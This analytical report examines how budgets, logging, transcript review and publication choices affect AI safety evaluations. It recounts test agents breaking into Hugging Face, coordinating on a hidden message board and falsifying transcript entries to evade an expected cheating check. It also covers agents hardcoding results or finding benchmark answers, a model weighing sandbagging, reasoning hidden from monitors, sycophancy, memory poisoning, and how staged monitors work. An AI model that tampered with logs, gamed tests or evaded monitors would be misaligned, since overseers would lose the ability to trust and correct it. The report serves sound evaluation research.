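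pass^4 = (ways to choose 4 of the correct answers) ÷ (ways to choose 4 of all 6 answers)

A model scores 1 on a question if it gives six correct answers, 0.33 (5 ÷ 15) if it gives five, and 0.07 (1 ÷ 15) if it gives four. A family's score is the product of the scores for its four versions, so a high family score requires consistency across repeats and across changes in wording or layout.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their family score averaged only 86%. If their errors had been spread evenly across all questions, their average success rate of 96.9% would have given a family score of about 60% (0.969^16). The actual score was higher because the errors were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, 97.5% on all four tries, and 97.9% on at least one of the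 four. Nearly all its errors therefore came from the roughly 2% of questions it got wrong every time.

Repetition alone explains little of the drop from 97% to 86%. For the top five models, requiring four correct answers to the same question reduced the average only to 95.5%. The rest of the drop came from requiring the model to answer all four versions of a question correctly. An evaluator of strong models who can run only four attempts might therefore learn more by writing four versions of a question than by asking one version four times. Repeats matter more for weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest-ranked model in the main comparison, fell from 68.7% on one try to 52.6% on four.

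Models that look close on single answers can also differ widely under a strict standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on the family score. About 4 points of the larger gap came from refusals, which counted as failures.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use. The figures measure reliability on simple tasks, not safety, but the same calculation applies to a safety rule, and evaluators can afford to run it on questions with short answers.

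Repeated runs of agent evaluations quickly become unaffordable. Hugging Face's overview cites a TAU-bench result in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. It puts the cost of running every test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times at about $320,000, and the cost of eight PaperBench runs for a single agent at more than $75,000. Kapoor and colleagues write that high costs "forced" them to rely on single runs for most evaluations, so cost is a documented reason for not measuring consistency. The leaderboard's team has since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

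### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures would be serious even if they happened only once in 100,000 tasks. A test may well produce none of them, so the evaluator needs to know how high the failure rate could be even when no failures appear.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

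(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well for more than about 50 trials but overstates the bound for very small tests.

The table shows what $10,000 buys at different prices. The price of a short prompt is an assumption based on 1,000 tokens at $2 per million. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the price of a costly software repair, which is for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning.

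| Type of trial | Cost per trial | Trials for $10,000 | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat prompt | $0.002 | 5 million | 0.00006% |
| Average leaderboard rollout | $1.84 | About 5,400 | 0.055% |
| Costly software repair | $32 | 312 | 1% |
| PaperBench attempt, with grading | $475 | 21 | 13% |

An agent that fails on 0.055% of tasks would fail about 550 times in a million. A developer could spend $10,000 on average-priced rollouts, see no failures and still be unable to rule out that failure rate. With the same money, a chat test gives an upper bound about 900 times lower, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a precise result. But the chat test bounds only the rate of harmful replies, and Gupta and colleagues showed that models often make unsafe tool calls in response to requests they refuse in chat.

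The bounds also depend on the scorer and the choice of tasks. If the scorer catches half the failures, the bound for the average rollout doubles to 0.11%. If the 5,400 rollouts were 100 attempts at each of 54 tasks, the evaluator would learn a lot about those tasks but much less about what the agent does elsewhere. The chat figure is too optimistic because it leaves out scoring. If a judge model cost another $0.002 per reply, the evaluator could afford only half as many prompts.

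Forecasting may reduce the number of trials needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query in a test would produce a harmful behaviour, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, and they used this pattern to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. The method depends on the pattern continuing beyond the test, and estimating the probabilities requires more than a single reply to each query.

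### Why a small sample can rank models but not clear them

Evaluators on a tight budget can object that much of this spending is wasteful, and good evidence supports them for older kinds of benchmark. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, which could then cost more than $10,000 per model. They cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the ranking of models. Their method tests every model with a little computation and uses more only on those that seem to be near the top.

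HELM's ranking stayed stable with far fewer questions per subject, but not with fewer subjects. Even the full benchmark could not reliably separate models that were next to each other in the ranking, so a smaller test could not lose much fine detail.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks and their results depend on the scaffold. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face's overview rounds to a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. The smaller tests ranked agents well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full ranking, but were much worse at predicting their actual scores. They explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest comparison, 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

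A ranking is enough to choose between models, but a developer can't tell from it whether the best one is safe enough to release. Three models that fail on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of tasks rank the same as three that fail on 10%, 20% and 30%.

Ndzomga's filter would be a poor way to shorten a safety test, though Ndzomga does not propose it for that purpose. The filter works because tasks that half of the agents pass are the most useful for telling which agents are better. In a test of behaviour, it would remove every situation in which more than 70% of models act safely, and rare failures occur in those situations. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it would remove the hardest tasks, including those that only the newest model can do. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark when capabilities improve sharply.

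Hardy and colleagues add that testing more tasks can be a poor use of money. They analysed 30,859 rollouts on 22 benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the difference between scores would persist under new conditions. The figure was at least 0.94 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, for rankings of the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the figures for models by at most 0.10, because each benchmark had been run with so few scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected figure from 0.44 to 0.75.

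A developer that will release a model inside one scaffold can therefore get a reliable ranking with a moderate amount of compute. If outsiders can build their own scaffolds, the developer needs to test several, and adding more tasks in a single scaffold is no substitute.

Small samples are also good at finding common failures. If an agent acts unsafely in 30 of 100 rollouts, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show a problem without running 5,000 more. At $1.84 each, 100 rollouts cost $184. A low budget is therefore a weak excuse for not testing an agent at all, although it does give readers good reason to doubt a claim that the agent's failures are extremely rare.

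### Who is short of money

Cost explains gaps in outside testing better than it explains gaps in developers' own tests. According to Hugging Face's overview, training a leading language model costs $50 million to $100 million. A PaperBench run costs $9,500, less than 0.02% of that, but three runs on each of six models, a reasonable size for an academic study, would cost more than $150,000. The overview argues that academics, journalists and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability, which leaves the most expensive testing to the companies that build the models. Sharing full results would spare some groups from paying for the same runs again.

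When a developer skips a test it could afford, the price of computation is probably not the main reason. The developer may have too little time before a release or too few specialists to design and check the test, which are also matters of convenience. It may also expect an embarrassing result. Some tests, however, are too expensive even for a developer. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about 3 million rollouts without a failure, which would cost $5.5 million at the leaderboard's average price per rollout.

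Falling prices offer a way to test how much cost matters. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. If cost was keeping evaluators from repeating tests, they should have repeated them more often on o3 after the cut, but not on models whose prices stayed the same. Researchers could check this in published evaluations that give the date and number of runs.

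## What gets logged and what gets read

An evaluator who runs 5,000 rollouts gets a transcript and a score for each. The transcripts contain most of the information about how the agent behaved, including any harm it did on the way to a correct answer. But to use this information, the evaluator has to record the transcripts in enough detail, store them and find someone to read them.

### From an event to a number

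Suppose a test puts an agent in charge of an airline's customer service. The agent tries to charge a ticket to the wrong person's credit card, and the payment system rejects the charge. This attempt has to get through five steps before it can affect a published figure.

| Step | What has to happen | How the attempt can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Software records the attempt as it happens | The software records only completed payments |
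| Kept | The record survives until someone needs it | The company deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Searchable | An investigator can find the record among thousands | The logs don't include the cardholder's name |
| Read | A person or model looks at the record and recognises the mistake | The reader checks only failed tasks, and the agent later completed this one |
| Counted | The evaluator includes the attempt in a metric | The metric is the share of customers who got a ticket |

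If each share below refers to the events that survived the previous step, then:

events counted = events × share captured × share kept × share found × share recognised × share included in the metric

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts. The software captures 90% of them, the company keeps 80% of those records, a search finds half of the kept records, readers recognise 70% of the attempts in the search results, and the metric includes all of those. The published count is 252. An evaluator who knew these shares could work back to 1,000, and could estimate some of them by, for example, planting known incidents in the logs. But if any share is zero, the count is also zero, and the agent looks as if it never made a mistake.

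Losses at the first two steps are usually permanent. An evaluator who kept full transcripts can write a better search or a new metric a year later, but can't recover an action that the software never recorded. When money is short, it therefore makes sense to cut spending on reading before cutting spending on recording.

### Which records survived the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the records contained and lacked.

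The agents had left each other messages on an improvised message board. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for the message board's location instead and supplied a much larger set. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after receiving more data, so the original search had limited what the investigators could learn.

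The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within its limits on time and computation. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI retrieved.

While dealing with a security problem on 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software that hosted an earlier set of messages, which erased them. Security explains this loss better than cost does. Many transcripts also lacked small parts of an agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated environments sometimes reset and wiped recent history.

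Finding out how much is missing from a transcript requires a second record to compare it with. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, in which an agent had made the recorded output of a command differ from the real output. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, though they acknowledge that more ambitious tampering would be harder to detect.

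The agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected a model to read them and check for cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check. An improperly obtained answer could therefore have earned the same full marks as a legitimate one. OpenAI's reason for omitting the check is unknown. The omission fits a consistent pattern of choosing the simpler scorer, but on its own it is weak evidence that convenience was the reason.

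Keeping good logs and reading them promptly doesn't guarantee a response either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. More logging would not have helped, because staff had found the activity but misjudged how serious it was.

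### Reading a sample

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that reading every transcript is impractical for large datasets. They recommend reading a sample before doing any automated analysis.

A random sample is likely to miss rare events. Suppose 50 transcripts out of 10,000 contain an incident, and someone reads 1% of the 10,000 at random. Each incident has a 99% chance of staying outside the sample, so:

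chance of seeing at least one incident = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The reader will therefore probably see no incidents, even though there were 50. The table gives the chance for other numbers of incidents and larger samples.

| Transcripts with an incident | 1% read | 5% read | 10% read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

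These figures assume the reader recognises every incident. A reader who notices only half of them has a 22% chance of finding at least one of the 50 in a 1% sample. A perfect reader would need to read about 6% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one.

An evaluator can do better by choosing what to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at agents that hit a limit, tasks whose scores varied widely across attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. They also recommend reading more from rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis.

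An evaluator who oversamples in this way needs to correct for it before reporting an overall rate. Suppose 5% of conversations involve a crisis. The evaluator reads 100 crisis conversations and 100 others, and finds bad advice in 20 of the first group and one of the second. The raw rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%. The rate for crisis conversations is still 20%, and a random sample of 200 would have contained only about ten of them.

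Software can search all the transcripts, but simple keyword searches miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues describe a test of hacking ability in which agents scored unexpectedly low. They read some of the transcripts and found agents that had called a necessary step "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. To find out how common this was, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading showed that other agents had refused without using any of these words, and that different models refused in different ways. An evaluator who relied on the scores would have mistaken refusal for inability, and the keyword search would have corrected only part of that mistake.

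*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) advises evaluators looking for rare, serious events to worry more about missed events than false alarms, because a person can check a short list by hand. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 10,000 show an agent deleting a database. A broad search flags 200 transcripts, including 8 of the 10, and a person reads all 200. If that person had read 200 random transcripts instead, they would have had only an 18% chance of finding even one deletion.

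Language models can now do much of the reading. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators write that a similar study without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI provided free. Most outside groups could not have afforded it.

The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour sound more innocent than it was. The readers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Scale and lack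 of time are documented reasons for using AI readers here, but they affected the quality of the reading more than the choice of what to study.

### What the leaderboard's scores had hidden

Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to read transcripts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They applied Docent, a tool that searches for behaviours a researcher describes in words, to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. They say they chose it partly because it was easy to write new descriptions and to connect the tool to their logs.

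On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, the team found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two benchmarks of scientific programming, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Such a shortcut can receive the same score as honest work.

Failures were just as hard to interpret. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks, so many of the agents that failed may have been able to do the task. The figure doesn't measure how often agents behaved dangerously, because not every instruction concerns safety. Across the three benchmarks, agents also met an obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

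The most serious problem for safety is that very different failures get the same score. A benchmark for web agents gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that publishes a user's credit card details while trying to find the answer. In flight-booking tests, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had paid with the wrong card. A company choosing between two agents with the same accuracy could not tell from the scores that one of them misuses customers' cards.

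Transcript reading also exposed a fault in the test itself. One scaffold for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench Airline included worked examples for the agent to imitate, and some were real tasks from the benchmark. The team noticed the leak only after paying for the runs, and withdrew the results.

Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This measures how often a flag is correct but not how many cases Docent missed, so some of these behaviours may have been more common than reported.

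Kirgis and colleagues collected similar findings from several evaluators. In one, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered this, so better scoring of its answers could not have revealed it. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests that report only success or failure as simple and easy to run on a large scale, which plausibly explains their popularity. But this explanation is an inference about other people's motives, and the evidence is consistent with it without proving it. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that make software for reading logs, which gives them an interest in promoting it.

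Even a published transcript can be wrong about what the agent did. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 TAU-bench Airline records from the leaderboard. The grader checks an agent's work by carrying out the correct actions in the same simulated booking system. The software added these actions to the agent's list of actions, and Liu found them in 68% of the records. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence appeared even though the agent had used no tools. Someone counting unauthorised changes to bookings could have blamed the agent for changes that the grader made.

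Liu also found that many results had never been graded. The benchmark grades a conversation only if it ends in one of the expected ways, such as a transfer to a human agent. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations differently, so the software graded only 51% of them and stored the rest as failures, compared with 98% graded for a scaffold built for the benchmark. On tasks involving the booking database, grading every conversation raised the general scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap between the two scaffolds.

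The audit also showed that the software had counted some costs twice, so some of the leaderboard's prices are too high. Liu attributes all these errors to interactions between pieces of software that each worked sensibly alone. Nobody chose a worse metric to save money, so these are not cases of convenience. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings within five weeks, but left the numbers unchanged. Liu could find the errors without running any agents because the team had kept and published its transcripts.

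### Attempts and outcomes

An evaluator with complete transcripts still has to decide whether to count harmful actions that were blocked. In the airline example, the payment system rejected the wrong charge, so the evaluator would include it only if they counted attempts.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared the two measures in a simulated bank. They asked two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Some requests were plain, while others were ambiguous, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency. None told the model to break the rules.

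Each request ran in three conditions. In one, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In another, it could make transfers, and the software recorded violations but let them go through. In the third, the software blocked prohibited transfers and recorded the attempts. With two models, this came to 1,500 runs.

On requests that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of the runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of the runs without blocking. In the text-only condition, it never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral gave such advice in 18% of its text-only replies to the arithmetic requests, so the paper's summary wrongly describes both models as fully compliant in text.

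Yu and colleagues conclude that outside controls suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. But the 41% comes from the condition in which nothing was blocked, so blocking cannot explain the gap. The requests were identical, and the researchers had removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so each model's first action should have been the same in both conditions. Yet in their own example, the model split a $2,000 payment in two when violations could go through and tried to send the full amount when they could not, so something else must have differed between the conditions.

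In the runs with blocking, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and, if the blocking worked as intended, completed none. An evaluator who logged only completed transfers would have reported no violations. The 82% comes from an older model on a single task, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents break rules, but logging only completed transfers would miss blocked attempts by any model.

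Counting attempts also requires fewer trials than counting completed violations. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of prohibited transfers. A model that attempts a prohibited transfer in 82% of tasks would complete one in 0.82% of tasks, while a model that attempts one in 2% of tasks would complete one in 0.02%. In a test of 50 tasks, the first model would have a 66% chance of completing none and the second a 99% chance, so an evaluator who counted only completed transfers would probably see no difference between them. Counting attempts would be expected to show about 41 from the first model and one from the second.

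Outcomes are still the better measure of the harm a system does while its safeguards are working. Attempts better indicate what would happen if a safeguard failed, but they are harder to interpret. An agent may make a prohibited call by mistake or repeat the same blocked call ten times, so counting the tasks that contain an attempt is usually better than counting every call.

Yu and colleagues write that evaluators rarely measure attempts, but they don't count how many do. The difficulty of logging is unlikely to be the main reason, since software that blocks an action has already identified it and can log it with almost no extra work. Habit may be one reason, and a developer may also prefer not to publish a number that makes its model look worse.

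### Visible reasoning as a log

A model's written reasoning can reveal why it took an action. Evaluators can search it much like any other text, so checking it for cheating or deception takes little effort. But the model writes this record itself, and training can change what it includes.

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts in 300 of 1,000 tasks and mentions them in 200. Afterwards, it still takes them in 300 but mentions them in only 50. An evaluator who counted shortcuts by searching the reasoning would report a 75% fall, although the true number had not changed. To find the other 250, the evaluator would have to examine what the model did, which takes more work.

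Some reasoning never appears in writing. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Scientific difficulty explains better than convenience why measurements miss reasoning that a model never puts into words. A larger budget can pay for storing and reading everything the model writes, but the log still won't contain that reasoning. Convenience and access matter more for outside evaluators, who often cannot see the full reasoning even when the model writes it down.

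### Storage and reading in live use

Developers can also monitor agents while they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face break-in, reports that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies considerably between types of work. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

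OpenAI's system works in stages to save computation. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The cost of a two-stage system is:

overhead = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of full investigation

Suppose the first check uses 5% as much compute as the activity being monitored, and a full investigation uses 150%. If the first check flags 10% of the activity for investigation, the overhead is 5% + 0.1 × 150%, or 20%, compared with 150% for investigating everything. However, any incident the first check misses never reaches the investigators.

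Many outside evaluators could afford to spend an extra 20% on monitoring. At the leaderboard's average price, an evaluator with $10,000 could run about 5,400 rollouts without monitoring or about 4,500 with it. If no failures appeared, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.055% to 0.067%. The evaluator would lose a little precision but have every transcript checked. But detectors of internal activity need access to the model, so outsiders testing a closed model would have to monitor its text instead, which could cost a different amount.

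Before the break-in, OpenAI did not monitor all training and other use of models that involved tools. It says it concentrated on the work it considered most risky, though cost may also have influenced what it chose to monitor. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expanded monitoring after the break-in, with no sign that monitoring had become cheaper, which suggests that it could have paid for more of it earlier.

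Under the new rules, if the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Monitoring customers' conversations has a different limit. Some AI companies sign zero data retention agreements with business customers, under which they do not keep prompts or replies. A hospital or law firm may insist on this before it uses a model. The company can't later search those conversations for a harm that nobody had thought of when they took place.

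Privacy is a good reason not to keep these records. Conversations with chatbots can contain medical details, legal problems and company secrets, and a store of them could leak or attract people with no right to read them. These risks would remain even if storage were free, so the resulting gap in safety evidence is not due to convenience.

The gap can still be serious when a harm develops over several sessions. Kasneci and Kasneci describe agents that save false or malicious content in their long-term memory and later treat it as established knowledge. Suppose that in March an agent reads a document containing a false rule about approving payments, and in May it follows the rule. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, an investigator in May can see the bad payment but not where the rule came from. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that safety checks should therefore follow whole interactions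 over time.

A company can reduce the conflict by scoring conversations as they happen and keeping only the totals. It could then report how often a classifier detected dangerous medical advice, for example, without storing what any patient wrote. But nobody could check the classifier's labels afterwards or apply a better definition of dangerous advice to the same conversations. Privacy is a much weaker reason to discard transcripts of a developer's own tests when the customers in them are simulated.

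## Which results companies publish

Even if a developer runs a good test and reads every transcript, outsiders learn the result only if the developer publishes it. Developers usually publish safety results in system cards, which Google calls model cards, or on public dashboards, web pages that summarise results for several models. By this stage the developer has already paid for the test, so reputation and commercial interest are stronger explanations for an unpublished result than cost.

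### From a launch review to a system card

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of ChatGPT's models in spring 2025. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, had experts chat with each version informally, and tested whether it met a minimum safety standard. If a version looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried it with those of users on the old version.

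Only some of these results could stop a launch. The safety tests that could do so mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating false information as fact), but it used those results more to track progress. It described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a smaller update could reach users without one.

A result can disappear at several points. Researchers may study a behaviour without turning their experiment into a launch test. Managers may use a test only for internal tracking. System card writers may leave a result out or describe it without numbers, and dashboard editors may choose other results from the card. Outside testers also depend on the card's writers to include their findings. In a statement for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it reports findings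 from groups such as METR "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model used only internally may not have one. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing risk reports every three to six months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page August 2026 report covered an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

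Companies can also publish model cards late. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but a week later it had still not published a model card. When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the delay and the lack of important results suggested Google had not finished testing. He said Google might instead have finished but be holding back the results until it released the model to all users. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had saved time by postponing tests or had withheld results it already had.

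Companies sometimes use one model's results as evidence about another. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) relies on an assessment of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google judged that the newer model had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas, though it ran extra tests on hacking.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, without human experts or participants, because the model is not among the most capable. This saves money, but it also reflects a judgement about risk. Anthropic already assumed that Haiku 5.5 could help people make known weapons and applied matching safeguards, so a more expensive test of that ability would probably not have led to stricter treatment. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic reasoned that stronger models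 had not reached its threshold. This second argument is weaker because Haiku 5.5 outperformed two of those models on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA.

Prioritizing one risk can also leave another entirely untested. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of companies, reports that Anthropic prioritized biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not evaluate chemical risk, either internally or through outsiders.

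### Three public summaries

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) compares the company's models on four kinds of test. Anthropic's hub gives each model its own summary, and Google publishes separate cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 14 cards dated from July to early November 2026. The table uses the Gemini 3.6 Flash card as an example.

| | OpenAI's hub, 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's hub, 2 October 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash card, July 2026 |
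|---|---|---|---|
| Safety properties | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, hallucination, and whether the model puts higher-priority instructions first | Differ by model, such as honesty, elections, eating disorders or resistance to hidden instructions | Unsafe replies to text and images, safety in several languages, tone, and unjustified refusals |
| Scoring | An automatic grader for forbidden content, and accuracy on factual questions | Often another AI model, with expert review of some tests | Automatic, with manual review of flagged replies |
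| Form of result | Scores for each model | Scores and written findings | Change from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and written findings from red teaming |
| Updates | "Periodically" | As new models appear | With each model, and sometimes later |
| Stated omissions | Other safety tests, and anything other than text | Other tests, which the system cards cover | Other internal tests, and details in earlier cards |
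| Stated reason | None for the choice of tests | To condense long documents | The model builds on an earlier one |

All three companies acknowledge that their summaries are incomplete, but they don't explain why they chose these results over others. Anthropic's models are harder to compare because their summaries cover different topics. The summary for Claude Opus 5.5 covers conversations about eating disorders, the one for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness, and the one for Haiku 5.5 covers elections. Someone choosing between the three for a health service would need the full system cards. The summaries also include unfavorable results. Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to 95.64% of single risky requests about eating, slightly below the 96.89% for Opus 5, and Sonnet 5.5 was more likely than Sonnet 5 to say something it believed was false when pressured.

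Cost doesn't easily explain why Google publishes only the changes in its results. Google DeepMind reports that the rate of unsafe replies on text fell by 1.35 percentage points. A fall from 2% to 0.65% would remove about two-thirds of the unsafe replies, while a fall from 40% to 38.65% would remove about 3% of them. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. They also can't add up the changes from successive model cards, because Google has revised its tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

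Google needed both absolute rates to calculate the change, so publishing them would have taken almost no extra work. In the same card, Google publishes absolute capability scores alongside competitors' scores. There may be a scientific reason for the difference, because Google's reviewers found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so an absolute rate could make the model look worse than it is. But Google could have published the rate with that explanation. The absolute rates are a clear case of results that a company measured but did not publish. Reputation explains the omission better than convenience does, though Google does not state its motive.

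OpenAI, by contrast, still publishes results from a test that now reveals little. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports scores on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, but acknowledges that recent models score close to perfect and that the test is no longer useful for detecting small changes. Keeping the test takes little effort, lets readers compare system cards, and would still reveal a sharp decline.

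OpenAI's hub also includes a stricter measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals. It scores the model against only the most effective 10% of known techniques for each prompt. If a model resists 27 of 30 techniques on a prompt, its average score is 90%, but its score on this measure is zero because only the three that succeeded are counted. The stricter score is more relevant when an attacker can try all 30.

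Existing tools have also influenced which items go into published tests. For the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI used a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that a moderation tool had already scored. It took the 200 highest-scoring conversations in each category and had an automatic grader judge the model's replies. This finds abusive conversations efficiently, but it leaves out harmful requests that the moderation tool doesn't recognise.

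In a long system card, presentation affects which results readers notice. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers object that Anthropic reported declines in safety with little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. For example, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and they credit Anthropic with providing more information than its competitors on some subjects.

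The criticism is too strong on one point. It lists the handling of self-harm among the declines, but Anthropic discloses this decline in the card's opening summary. The company adds that new instructions on its website, claude.ai, largely dealt with the problem. Those instructions do not automatically protect people who use the model through another company's app, so readers need both the result and the details of the remedy.

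### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users even when doing so is dishonest or against their real interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

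The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded good responses in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

| Signal before launch | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
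| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
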